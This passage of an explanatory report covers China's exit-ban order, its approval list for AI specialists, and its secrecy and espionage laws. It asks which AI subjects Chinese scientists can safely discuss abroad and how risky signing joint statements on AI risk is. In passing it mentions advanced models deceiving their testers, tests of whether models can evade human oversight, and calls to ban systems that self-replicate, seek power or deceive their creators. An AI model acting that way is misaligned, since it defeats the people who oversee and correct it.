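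吳 nevertheless describes the order as providing a legal basis for the later tightening. The order may have encouraged officials, but the list came first. Bloomberg reported the approval requirement in May, two months before the State Council issued the order. The agencies may have been relying on an older law or an internal instruction, but Bloomberg did not identify one in that report.

The two measures also affect different trips. A refusal of approval stops the trip a specialist has requested, while an exit ban for something done abroad stops later trips. A scientist could therefore attend one forum without difficulty and then be unable to attend another for up to three years.

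Song and Guan explain, in a passage on public officials, that an employer's approval to travel does not prevent another authority from imposing an exit ban. Travelling without the employer's approval is generally an internal matter. Border officers can enforce an exit ban only after a competent authority has formally imposed it and informed them.

It is unclear whether the same is true of listed specialists at private companies. If it is, a founder who ignored the approval requirement might get through passport control, although few would want to take the risk. Bloomberg's report does not mention any penalty for leaving without approval.

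### Could a talk, an answer or a signature lead to an exit ban?

A specialist on the approval list needs permission to travel to a forum, whatever they plan to do there. As reported, the requirement applies only to travel, so it would not cover a talk by video or a signature given from home, though a university may have its own rules for online events. Article 4, by contrast, applies according to what the person does.

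The technology ground applies only to a speaker who has already broken a rule on exports or a related subject. The commerce and science ministries maintain the main catalogue of controlled technologies. Nye and Sun explain that technologies on its prohibited list may not leave China, while exporters of those on its restricted list need a letter of intent from the provincial commerce authorities before negotiating and a licence before the transfer.

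Before travelling, a scientist can look up a technology in the July 2025 catalogue, which a research centre at Georgetown University has translated (CSET, 2025). Each entry has a name, a set of "control points" and a code that indicates whether the technology is prohibited or restricted. A talk based on a published paper is probably safe, since anyone abroad can already read the paper, but Article 4 contains no explicit exemption for published research or academic meetings.

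Answering a technical question is riskier. Suppose an engineer from a Chinese AI company presents a paper in Singapore, and someone in the audience asks how the company trained its model on Chinese chips. A helpful answer might include the company's unpublished know-how, and the engineer has only a few seconds to decide whether any of it is controlled.

Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether oral communications, cloud storage, remote access and the use of portable devices could count as transfers of controlled technology, but they do not say when a conversation would count. They name AI researchers among the staff who need particular attention, and recommend written records and clear limits on what travellers may share. They also advise key technical staff to confirm before a trip whether the relevant content is controlled, which is easier to do for slides than for answers to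 audience questions.

China's outbound-investment rules, which took effect on 1 July 2026, treat some technical advice as a form of technology transfer. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, an article by Oxford doctoral student Alexander Yen published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, quotes the rules as restricting "providing technical guidance across borders" in connection with prohibited exports. They also restrict sending technical staff abroad and training people there. The rules would not normally apply to a conference, because a visiting speaker is not making an investment, but they might apply to a longer collaboration in which a company's engineers helped a foreign partner.

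Article 4 is also unclear about which rules count. The Chinese text lists export control and technology trade, followed by the word *deng* (等), which can either close a complete list or mean "and so on". Sinocism translates it as "or other regulations". On that reading, a breach of data-security rules might also lead to a ban if it could endanger technological security. The technology ground does not require the act to happen abroad, so an engineer who answers the same question by video from Hangzhou faces the same risk.

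The technology ground would hardly apply to signing a joint statement, because signing transfers no technology. The ground for acts abroad requires an unlawful or criminal act, and nothing in Article 4 makes it unlawful to endorse a statement on AI risk. To ban a professor who signed a call for limits on AI development while in Venice, officials would have to identify a law that the signature broke. This ground covers only acts abroad, so it would not apply if the professor had signed in Beijing.

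However, officials would not need a court ruling. HRIC (2026), the newsletter of Human Rights in China, notes that the order gives embassies and provincial governments a role in judging what someone has done abroad. A provincial government would often know about a meeting in Europe only from the embassy's account. Although the order's text gives little reason to expect a ban for a signature, a signer would have little protection under this procedure if officials decided that the signature was unlawful.

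### The official reply and the worry about vague terms

On the day the order took effect, the National Immigration Administration said that it would not affect normal tourism, family visits, study or business travel, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities*, 2026). The statement did not mention conferences. An unnamed professor at China People's Police University told the newspaper that the technology provision does not target academic exchanges, because it applies only when a person has broken a relevant rule and their conduct may endanger industrial or technological security.

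ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports a similar reassurance from the Cyberspace Administration of China. The week before, the agency had posted online that the measures were for people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel.

Global Times was responding to foreign coverage, and quoted Reuters as saying that the rules barred citizens "deemed a potential threat to national technology security", which omits the need for a violation. The professor is right that the text requires one, and Song and Guan read it the same way. But the second condition is easy to meet, because the conduct only has to be something that may cause harm. Article 4 also does not require a court or an independent body to establish the violation before a ministry acts on it.

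The immigration administration's statement covered the order but not the approval list, so both it and Bloomberg's reports could be accurate. The order may leave ordinary travel unrestricted even if a listed researcher at DeepSeek still needs permission to go on holiday.

Some analysts worry that officials will interpret the order's terms broadly. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP, in an article published by The New Indian Express, that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". He said outsiders would learn how China applies the rules only once there were cases. He cited Min Zin, a US political analyst whom Chinese authorities took into custody in Yunnan in June 2026, as a warning. China says Min Zin is suspected of breaking its laws. His case involves a foreigner and has no reported connection with AI, so it is a poor guide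 to how officials would treat a Chinese computer scientist.

Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore told AFP that the restrictions "send a message" that China will act to prevent leaks in sensitive areas. Sending that message may not require many bans, because an engineer who isn't sure which details are controlled has good reason to leave out more than the law requires.

### The founders of Manus and other known cases

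The authorities stopped two AI founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China months before Order No. 841 existed. Their company, Manus, makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). In mid-2025 it moved its legal home and about 40 core technical staff from China to Singapore, and the US technology company Meta later agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. According to Nye and Sun, the authorities summoned the two founders to Beijing in March 2026 and banned them from leaving the country while officials reviewed the sale. The government prohibited the deal on 27 April.

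The government based the exit bans on the existing Exit and Entry Administration Law. When it blocked the sale, it did not cite any entry on AI agents in the catalogue of controlled technologies. It treated the technology as subject to Chinese jurisdiction because Manus had developed it in China. Scientists therefore can't fully judge their risk of an exit ban by checking the catalogue.

But the Manus case was about the sale of a whole company, with its technology and staff. It shows what officials will do to keep a business from coming under American ownership, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would treat a researcher who gives a talk. Bloomberg's sources said the approval list was not necessarily connected with Manus, although preventing technology leaks was a goal of the policy.

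The cases in the Wall Street Journal's 2025 report are closer to conference travel, but they don't clearly show that the controls kept a speaker away from an AI forum. Liang Wenfeng may have had other reasons for missing the Paris summit, and the Taipei Times does not give the purpose of the other founder's US trip. Organisers also have difficulty detecting refusals, since a specialist who does not get approval can simply decline the invitation.

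### What about university scientists?

The state restricted some university scientists' travel years before it extended the controls to private companies. Bloomberg's May report calls them "prominent college researchers", and 吳 adds that some of the older restrictions also affected relatives. Neither gives numbers or explains which researchers count as prominent. 黃 describes the group as researchers in sensitive fields and some top scholars, which could include many AI professors or very few.

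Rules on private travel show more clearly how such restrictions work. Nye and Sun examined internal documents from 2015 to 2017, including one from Zhongnan University of Economics and Law. Staff on a register had to hand in their passports and their permits for Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. Serving officials at or above the rank of deputy bureau chief generally got approval only in special circumstances.

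Some public employers have since gone further. Nye and Sun cite an October 2023 Voice of America report that some workplaces required ordinary employees to sign a confidentiality pledge or find a colleague to act as guarantor before a personal trip. These rules apply to public employees in general, so they do not show whether the government treats AI professors more strictly than professors in other fields.

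The 2026 approval list has probably changed less for professors than for company researchers. Suppose three people in China are invited to the same AI workshop in Singapore. A professor at a public university needs the university's approval, as before. A DeepSeek researcher on the list now needs the state's approval, which they would not have needed a few years ago. An engineer at a small start-up who is not on the list may have to report the trip or may be free to go. Any of them could face an exit ban for breaking technology-export rules in a way that might endanger technological security.

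It is unclear whether any professors are on the new list, and Bloomberg's May report did not name anyone on it. The reports focus on private companies, but officials reportedly select people for their individual importance, so a university post would not necessarily exempt someone. A professor who also works for an AI company, as Tang Jie does at Zhipu, might need approval from both the university and the state.

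Bloomberg also warned that the restrictions could push ambitious engineers to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave. Fortune reported that Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent. If young researchers leave before they become important enough to list, some may later attend AI forums as employees of foreign companies and universities.

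## Which subjects are risky to discuss with foreigners?

Published research on AI safety is probably the easiest AI subject for a Chinese scientist to discuss with foreigners. Unpublished details of Chinese models, computing capacity or military systems are much riskier. State surveillance is awkward even when the facts are public, because an honest answer may depart from the official line. China seems to have published no list of AI subjects to avoid, apart from its catalogue of controlled technologies, so scientists have to judge the risk from broadly worded laws and Party rules.

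### What do the laws on secrets and espionage cover?

The main law on secrets is the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), in force in its current form since 1 May 2024. Article 5 obliges every citizen to guard state secrets, whether they are a professor or an engineer at a start-up. State secrets are matters with "a vital bearing on national security and interests" that only a limited number of people may know for a set period. Article 13 lists the fields they may come from, including science and technology and "national economic and social development", and allows the national secrecy administration to add any other matter. Ross (2024) notes in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* that lawmakers kept the original definition, so this breadth isn't new.

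Under Article 2, an unpublished technical result is a state secret only if someone has classified it by a legal procedure. Institutions are supposed to classify as little and as precisely as possible, according to the secrecy administration's classification rules, in force since May 2025. Official catalogues list the name, level and time limit for each type of secret, so scientists on classified projects should know which of their files are secret. A general idea that came out of such a project may be harder to judge, because the rules also cover "derived" secrets, which arise from carrying out work that is already classified.

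China's state secrets law covers conversation as well as documents. Article 57 prohibits touching on state secrets "in private contacts and correspondence" (在私人交往和通信中). NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) shows that the phrase was already in the 2010 version. Dinner conversation at a closed forum would probably count. The Chatham House rule would not help, since it only limits what listeners may repeat. Offenders face discipline at work, or prosecution if the breach amounts to a crime.

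The 2024 revision also added "work secrets" (工作秘密), which are unclassified. Article 64 describes them as matters that an institution produces or obtains in its work and whose disclosure would have "certain adverse effects" (一定不利影响). The draft had specified those effects as obstructing the institution's normal work or hurting national security or the public interest, and had required institutions to designate work secrets formally. Lawmakers dropped both provisions and left the details to separate rules. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, quoted by NBC Chicago, called the article "the most problematic" because individual departments might be overzealous in applying the label.

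Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* plays down the new article on work secrets. Civil servants have had to keep work secrets since a 2005 law, and the new article applies mainly to government agencies and related institutions, not to businesses or the public. That is a fair reading, but it may not exempt universities. Article 7 uses "institutions" for bodies that handle state secrets, which seems to include a university with classified projects. If a professor there advised a ministry on how to regulate AI models, the advice could be a work secret even though it was never classified.

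The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, also covers unclassified information. *China amends the Anti-Espionage Law* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, quotes the new definition of espionage, which includes "all documents, data, materials and articles concerning national security and interests". The firm warns that the law leaves key terms undefined. NCSC, the US government's counter-intelligence centre, makes the same point and concludes that almost any document could qualify. The centre has its own reasons to stress the danger, but the law firm's reading is similar.

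The risk also depends on who is listening. Under 2017 implementing rules for an earlier version of the law, a State Council security department decides which foreign bodies are spy organisations. That department or the police ministry decides which are "hostile organisations", meaning those that oppose China's political system and endanger its security. Officials can apply these labels to a foreign nonprofit even if it describes itself as independent, and a scientist may have no good way to find out how they see it.

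### Party discipline and official warnings

Remarks that break no law can still break Party discipline. Zhang explains that officials wrote the 1981 code of conduct for dealing with foreigners partly to prevent corruption and leaks, but also to stop people from voicing opinions that might damage China's image. The Party gradually added these rules to its constitution and disciplinary regulations. Almost any criticism could damage a country's image, and Zhang warns that how the rules work in practice is "highly fluid and contextual".

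*Chinese are told to shun contact with foreigners* (Christian Science Monitor, April 1981) reported on an internal directive warning people that foreigners were dangerous because they were constantly seeking information. That description would cover any colleague who asks questions at a workshop. The newspaper's sources did not disclose the wording, so it is unclear whether the directive and the code were the same document.

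Researchers hear warnings about espionage partly through their employers. Ministry of State Security rules from April 2021 make each institution responsible for guarding against spies and educating its staff about national security. Some institutions were already doing this. According to Zhang, the Yunnan Academy of Social Sciences told its scholars in 2018 to study the secrecy, national security and counter-espionage laws before travelling abroad or dealing with foreigners.

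In April 2026, the Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping posted a secrecy notice on its website for China's annual national security education day. The academy wrote that secrecy has no "outsiders" (局外人) and must extend wherever national security extends. This was a general appeal to the public, not a warning to AI researchers. But as the state treats more of AI as a security matter, this principle would bring more of their work under secrecy rules.

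### Leaks, opinions and the word *anquan*

Officials fear that natural scientists will leak technology and that social scientists will depart from the official line. Scientists who worry about leaks can limit themselves to published work, but this does not protect someone whose opinions are the problem. Wang Wen of Renmin University, whom Zhang cites, says scholars find it hard to use language that foreign audiences can relate to without departing from the official narrative.

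One result is that scholars wait for the state to take a position first. Wang found that 91% of the Chinese papers on the "community of common destiny", a foreign-policy slogan introduced in 2013 and 2014, appeared only after 2017. AI develops too fast for scientists to wait that long, and a scientist at a forum may be asked about an issue on which the state has not yet taken a position.

Discussing AI safety can raise fears about both technology leaks and foreign policy. For example, a computer scientist might tell a workshop that advanced models may deceive the people testing them. The talk may leak technology if the evidence comes from an unreleased Chinese model, and it is also about foreign policy if the speaker concludes that all countries should stop training such models. This double risk is an inference, however, and Zhang cites an earlier Leiden report that natural scientists are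 much less likely than others to face political interference in their work.

The technical and political sides are hard to keep apart in Chinese because *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", as in preventing accidents, and "security", as in protection against enemies. *Rengong zhineng anquan* (AI *anquan*) can therefore mean research on keeping AI systems under control, or work on defending the state against threats that involve AI. The same word appears in *guojia anquan*, "national security", a term that the secrecy and espionage laws depend on. A cautious administrator might well hesitate over an application to attend a foreign forum on AI *anquan*, though this is plausible rather than documented.

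English speakers can choose the milder word, "safety." At a January 2025 webinar, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, recommended safety as a subject. Lu said it was more technical and made common ground easier to find, since nobody wants AI out of control. In talks on cyberspace, by contrast, countries had accused each other of breaking norms that were hard to verify.

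### Which AI subjects are easy, and which are hard?

In *Topics for track IIs*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Guest and Williams (2024) look for AI topics that American and Chinese experts can discuss without leaking sensitive information. They want to keep these discussions from spreading the know-how to build more dangerous systems or revealing how capable a country's systems already are. A topic is fairly safe if people can discuss it without non-public information about technical details or capabilities.

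People can reveal a model's capabilities without meaning to. If a participant mentions that a company has begun testing its models for a particular danger, others may conclude that the models now pose that danger. Even a strong emphasis on AI-designed bioweapons could suggest that someone has seen worrying results.

The paper covers the risk of leaks rather than political risk, and it lists "red lines" for AI and new international institutions among the lower-risk topics. A Chinese scientist who discusses these topics may contradict the government without leaking anything. The political risks described below are therefore mostly inferences.

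Alignment methods, which aim to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, are mostly easy to discuss. Guest and Williams recommend work on stopping systems from seeking power, on detecting unusual behaviour and on interactions between several AI systems, because such work does little to make a model more capable. Training a model with human feedback is harder to discuss, since it makes the model more useful as well as safer, and an unpublished improvement could be valuable technology.

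Chinese experts also seem free to debate the future of the technology. At the Brookings webinar, Lu doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses human abilities). Dong Ting of Tsinghua said many Chinese experts thought a breakthrough was possible within about five years. Their colleague Xiao Qian described a fierce debate within China. None of them seemed worried about disagreeing in front of Americans.

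It is safer for scientists to discuss how to test AI models than to discuss the results for an unreleased Chinese model. Guest and Williams, who don't discuss Chinese models specifically, consider standards for auditors fairly safe to share, but point out that unpublished findings may reveal a system's design or abilities. They would sooner share methods for testing whether a model can evade human oversight than for testing whether it can help to build a weapon, because testers often deliberately bring out the ability they are looking for. Even published results might be awkward to discuss, because a bad one could embarrass a company the government is proud of.

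Computing capacity and chips are probably among the hardest civilian subjects to discuss with foreigners. Unpublished figures on how many foreign chips a laboratory has, or how well it trains models on Chinese ones, would help Washington judge whether its export controls are working. Criticising the controls is politically safer, because Beijing opposes them too. There is little direct evidence of what people say about chips in closed meetings. Guest and Williams were unsure whether export controls against China belonged on the agenda and left the question out of their paper.

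The general threat of AI-assisted hacking is fairly safe to discuss. R. David Edelman, an American who has taken part in a long-running dialogue with Tsinghua, said in the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026) that both governments worry about criminals or terrorists using AI for cyberattacks. But a Chinese scientist would take a much greater risk by describing what an unreleased model can break into, or which Chinese systems are vulnerable. Guest and Williams warn that a rival could exploit weaknesses revealed this way.

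Military AI is a dangerous subject for a scientist to raise alone, but experts discuss it in organised dialogues. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes a 2024 meeting where the Americans hoped to complete standards for testing military AI, including how to investigate accidents. In earlier rounds, the two sides found that they defined lethal autonomous weapons differently. A former senior US official told DefenseScoop that the Chinese preferred broad principles until exercises set in invented countries led them to discuss details.

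The same official assumed that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans. Chinese participants had reason to be equally careful, because the US team had met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards.

The one safe thing to say about nuclear command is that humans should control the decision to launch, a principle the Chinese and US presidents endorsed in November 2024. Answering a question about how China's own forces apply it would be risky, since Article 13 of the secrecy law covers national defence and the armed forces.

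Domestic surveillance and content control are hard to discuss mainly because they invite opinions. Guest and Williams note that China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and that few Americans would regard breaking this rule as misuse. A technical discussion of filters that block harmful requests can therefore become an argument about censorship, though the danger this poses to a computer scientist is again an inference. Foreign participants may hold back too, because a filter that blocks weapons instructions might also block political speech.

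### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Some Chinese scholars have been discussing AI, war and nuclear weapons with Americans since October 2019, in a Track II dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. The two institutions had held 11 rounds by January 2025, online during the pandemic and otherwise in third countries.

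Xiao, the centre's deputy director, told the Brookings webinar that the idea came from a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019. Brookings then approached the centre's head, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue for Brookings, said the Americans feared an arms race between two countries that hardly talked about AI. They also thought norms might spread from the two leading powers to other countries, as they had with nuclear weapons.

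Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, later led the American team. Xiao said the Chinese side had a pool of nearly 30 experts and the American side more than 20, although not everyone attended each round. The Minderoo Foundation, set up by the businessman Andrew Forrest, paid for the work.

The participants published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on subjects such as how AI systems can fail. Meserole thought the memos weakened a common argument for rushing military AI into use, which is that the other side doesn't understand the dangers and will rush anyway. He also credited dinners and side conversations with building trust, and Article 57 covers that kind of private contact.

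Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution designed scenarios for the group. The first set already included AI and nuclear use. Each scenario involved an accident that either country might have caused, and Schneider made sure nobody could tell which one had. The Chinese side sometimes proposed the scenarios. Later, at in-person meetings, Chinese and American participants played war games on the same team.

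The two sides also found that they lacked shared definitions, so they wrote a glossary of AI terms and published it in August 2024. Dong, who joined the working group in 2023, said that for terms like "meaningful human control", they wanted to understand why their definitions differed as well as look for agreement. Xiao said they had been encouraged by a glossary of nuclear terms, which the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of difficult talks.

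The experts agreed, among other things, that humans should control nuclear launch decisions. Kahl told the webinar that the group was proud that Presidents Biden and Xi had endorsed this principle at their meeting in Lima, but he did not say that the dialogue had caused the endorsement. Some influence is plausible because the experts had agreed first, but neither government has to explain where it got the idea.

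In the 2026 podcast, Edelman said the dialogue had survived because of "mutual interest", not "mutual trust". He also said unofficial talks let experts explore ideas while "governments have total deniability". Ryan Hass, who also takes part in the dialogue for Brookings, said some rounds seemed to achieve nothing and others a great deal.

Both speakers were American. In 2025 Xiao had spoken more warmly, saying that the experts had built mutual understanding and trust. This is compatible with Edelman's account, because Edelman meant trust between governments. Xiao also said that scholars should do preparatory work while governments were not ready to talk directly, and that each new round of sanctions made the dialogue harder.

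A scientist invited individually lacks the support that the Chinese members had at Tsinghua, where Fu Ying, a former vice minister, led the institution that agreed to the subject and a large team shared the work. The members could describe a nuclear crisis as an exercise between unnamed countries and publish nothing about it. A computer scientist who raised the same crisis at a conference would be speaking alone, on the record and about real countries. The Chinese speakers did not explain how they got permission or whether officials read their memos, so how much Fu Ying's standing protected the others can only be inferred.

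Even this group was more cautious in public. At the webinar, a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI compared. Nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that no one in the dialogue could speak for either military, and that the United States had published policies while the group was still waiting for comparable statements from China. The Americans had been silent too, so the pause doesn't prove that the Chinese panellists were afraid to answer. But Schneider could describe her government's published policies, while the Chinese panellists had much less to cite.

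## Why can signing a joint statement be riskier than speaking?

A Chinese scientist who signs a joint statement on AI risk publicly endorses its exact wording alongside the other signatories. People in China can later treat the signature as support for a foreign political position, whatever the signer meant. The danger is probably greatest with open letters that Western campaign groups write and circulate. It is smaller with the IDAIS statements, which Chinese scientists help to write and which mostly stay close to what Chinese officials say. There seems to be no public record of a Chinese employer or ministry punishing anyone for signing a statement on AI risk.

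### What a signature adds to a remark

A remark at a closed meeting leaves little trace. The Chatham House rule bars listeners from naming the speaker, and a speaker who goes too far can explain or withdraw the remark a minute later. A signed statement ties the signer's name, and usually their employer, to a fixed text. Anyone can find it years later, when the political mood may have changed. The signer can ask the organiser to remove their name, but copies and press reports will remain.

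A signature also leaves no room for reservations. Zhang Yizhe, whom Communications Today identifies as an associate professor at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit. It called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Zhang told the South China Morning Post, in *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, that he supported the security concerns but did not agree with everything in the letter. People who see only the list of signers will not learn of his reservation.

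Speaking in public can expose a scientist as much as signing a statement. In July 2023 Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council that there was a risk of AI "causing the extinction of humankind", and the state newspaper Global Times published the speech. The quotation is in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Zeng's remark went at least as far as the one-sentence statement on extinction risk he had signed in May, but at the UN he was speaking in his own words.

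Experts can also publish a joint text as members of a delegation. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) followed four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing on subjects including semiconductors. The China-U.S. Green Fund, a Chinese organisation, convened the talks with the American committee, and the document lists the members of both delegations. A Chinese expert on such a list has a Chinese host and fellow delegates, unlike someone who signs an open letter online.

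### Does a signature endorse a foreign position?

The argument that it does depends on five claims:

1. The signature is public and lasting.
2. The signer accepts words that other people wrote.
3. Those words carry foreign political assumptions.
4. People judge the signer partly by who else signed.
5. Someone with power over the signer notices and objects.

The claim about publicity is true of all the statements discussed here, but whether signers accept other people's words depends on the statement. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety wrote their texts before collecting names, so most signers could only accept the wording or decline to sign. The IDAIS statements are different. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the internet company Baidu, convened the first meeting with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the Center for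 Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). At the London meeting in April 2026, the scientists drafted the statement themselves over three days.

IDAIS also publishes its statements in Chinese, and the two versions do not always match, so Chinese colleagues who read only the Chinese text will hold a signer to slightly different words. In the 2023 English text, the signers warn that AI could "destabilize or disempower existing institutions". The Chinese text has "social mechanisms" (社会机制) instead of "institutions", which sounds less like a reference to a government. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains both versions of the London statement. The English version describes "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" as at stake, while the Chinese version gives hundreds of billions of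 dollars and tens of millions of lives. That difference looks like a translation error, and the choice of "social mechanisms" may have had no political purpose either.

The claim about foreign assumptions fits the pause letter best. Its signers ask whether people should let machines flood information channels with "propaganda and untruth". They object to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders" and expect AI to cause political disruption, "especially to democracy". A Chinese professor could agree with every technical point and still find these phrases awkward to explain to a university's Party committee.

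Extinction risk also used to sound like a foreign concern. A former international lawyer who writes Geopolitechs joined several expert discussions in 2024 and found that the Americans cared most about whether China took "existential risks" seriously, while most of the Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI despite US export controls. But by July 2026, as MIRI's memo records, President Xi Jinping was calling for measures to "forestall loss of control". A Chinese scientist who signs a warning about loss of control today is therefore repeating Xi's concern as much as a foreign one.

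An open letter can place a Chinese scientist's name beside those of people with whom it is politically awkward to be associated. Signers of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include five academics at mainland institutions. They also include a US congressman; Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister; and Nury Turkel, a Uyghur American lawyer at a conservative Washington think tank. Early signers could not know who would sign later.

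The signers of the October 2025 superintelligence statement were equally mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists the nationalist commentator Steve Bannon, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and Mike Mullen, formerly the highest-ranking US military officer. Zhang Yaqin signed both statements and was still signing for IDAIS in 2026, so appearing alongside such signers has evidently not ended his work abroad. Signing an IDAIS statement carries less of this risk because most of the signers attend the meeting.

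### Which words can a signer safely repeat?

A scientist can reduce the risk by signing a statement that repeats phrases Chinese leaders already use. The table compares official phrases with the first and latest IDAIS statements. Most of the official phrases come from the MIRI memo, which collects encouraging statements, so it is a good guide to what officials have said but not to how often they say it. The row on terrorists and criminals uses the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), which came out of a state-backed AI conference.

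| Idea | Official Chinese wording | IDAIS wording |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI "always under human control" (Xi Jinping, July 2026) | "Sufficient human control" (2023) |
| Emergency shutdown | A "stop button at critical moments" (China's UN ambassador, July 2023) | Shut down any system that crosses a red line (2023) |
| Rivalry | "Reckless competition among countries" is a danger (Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, January 2025) | "Rein in reckless competition" (2023) |
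| Terrorists and criminals | Keep AI from terrorists, extremists and organised crime (Shanghai Declaration, July 2024) | Stop attacks by non-state actors, "from terrorist groups to lone individuals" (2026) |
| Broad agreement | "A widely recognized safety governance framework" (Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025) | An "international coordination process" (2023) |
| The UN | An international institution "within the United Nations framework" (Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023) | Neither statement mentions the UN |

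The IDAIS signers wrote about reckless competition more than a year before Ding did, so they were not simply copying officials. Their wording may also overlap because both used the same common phrases.

Leaving out the UN may have been useful, because a call for an unspecified international process lets the Chinese signer think of the UN and the American signer think of something else. Geopolitechs reports that China's negotiators wanted the UN as the main channel for AI governance and objected to rules made by "small circles", meaning the United States and its allies. A statement that gave the leading role to a group of Western countries would contradict that position. But Beijing is not completely rigid about this. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, which came from a British summit outside the UN.

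Coalitions based on values are probably harder to accept. According to Geopolitechs, governments often suspect that other countries use talk of values to "denigrate and isolate them". If a statement asked the world's democracies to set the rules for AI, a mainland scientist who signed it would be endorsing China's exclusion. The London signers used the term "leading AI jurisdictions", which does not sort countries by political system.

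They also avoided making demands on China alone. The London statement gives the United States and China a special responsibility for coordination and asks each jurisdiction to build its own capacity to test advanced models. A statement asking only China to open its laboratories to inspectors would look like an American negotiating position, even if inspections were a good idea.

A pause is politically awkward because Chinese experts put so much weight on the right to development. The ambassador's stop button was for emergencies, whereas the 2023 letter would have stopped training before any emergency. People in China also had reasons other than fear to disagree over a pause. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), by Zeng Yi and colleagues, reports an anonymous online survey of 566 people in China. About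 27% supported the six-month pause and 31% opposed it. Another 30% thought a pause would not work, and about 6% wanted to pause research on all large models.

In the same survey, 91% of respondents supported mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for every large model used in public services, as did 83% of those who opposed the pause. The respondents were not a representative sample, but they answered without having to sign anything, and many who wanted safety rules still would not have signed the letter. An organiser would have found far more support among them for mandatory rules than for a pause.

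### Who signed which statement?

The table counts signers at mainland institutions, plus Fu Ying, whose entries give no employer. The figures for the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai meetings come from a copy of the IDAIS website. The first figures for the extinction-risk statement come from TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023), and the total for the superintelligence statement comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*.

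| Statement | All signers | Mainland signers |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | 31,810 | At least 2 |
| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | More than 370 at first | 3 at first, later at least 5 academics |
| IDAIS-Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 4 |
| IDAIS-Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 |
| IDAIS-Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 |
| IDAIS-Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 14 |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | More than 71,000 | At least 2 |
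| IDAIS-London, April 2026 | No count | At least 2 |

The figures for the open letters are minimums, based on names in the press or on the visible part of a list, and the real numbers may be much higher. The two people counted for the pause letter are Zeng Yi and Zhang Yizhe. The two counted for the superintelligence statement are Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, both named in Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The Shanghai count would be 15 if it included Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

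Mainland scientists were far more prominent among the IDAIS signers than among those of the open letters. This shows that some will sign demanding proposals, but because IDAIS invites them individually, it doesn't show how Chinese AI researchers in general would respond to either kind of text. In 2023 the IDAIS signers asked for compulsory registration of powerful models and independent audits, and wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in 2024 they called for a ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power or deceive their creators.

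These proposals would restrict AI developers more than the extinction-risk statement would, but they rely on government regulation, which China already uses. Some of the Chinese experts in the Geopolitechs account believed China was ahead of the United States on AI rules because its companies already had to carry out safety evaluations. They would have seen a call for compulsory audits as mainly a demand on the US government.

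The place of the meeting may matter as much as the text. Mainland scientists made up more than half of the signers in Beijing and almost half in Shanghai, but about a fifth in Oxford and a third in Venice. Staff of private companies also signed more often in China. The Beijing list includes the head of Zhipu, the head of research at ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and the head of the security company RealAI. In Venice, the only mainland signer listed with a post at a private company was Tang Jie, who was also a Tsinghua professor. Travel permission could explain these differences, but so could the cost of the trip or the hosts' choice of guests.

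### Would the milder statement be easier to sign?

The extinction-risk and superintelligence statements are each one sentence long, so a signer has few phrases to worry about, but the two statements call for very different things.

| | Extinction risk, 2023 | Superintelligence, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
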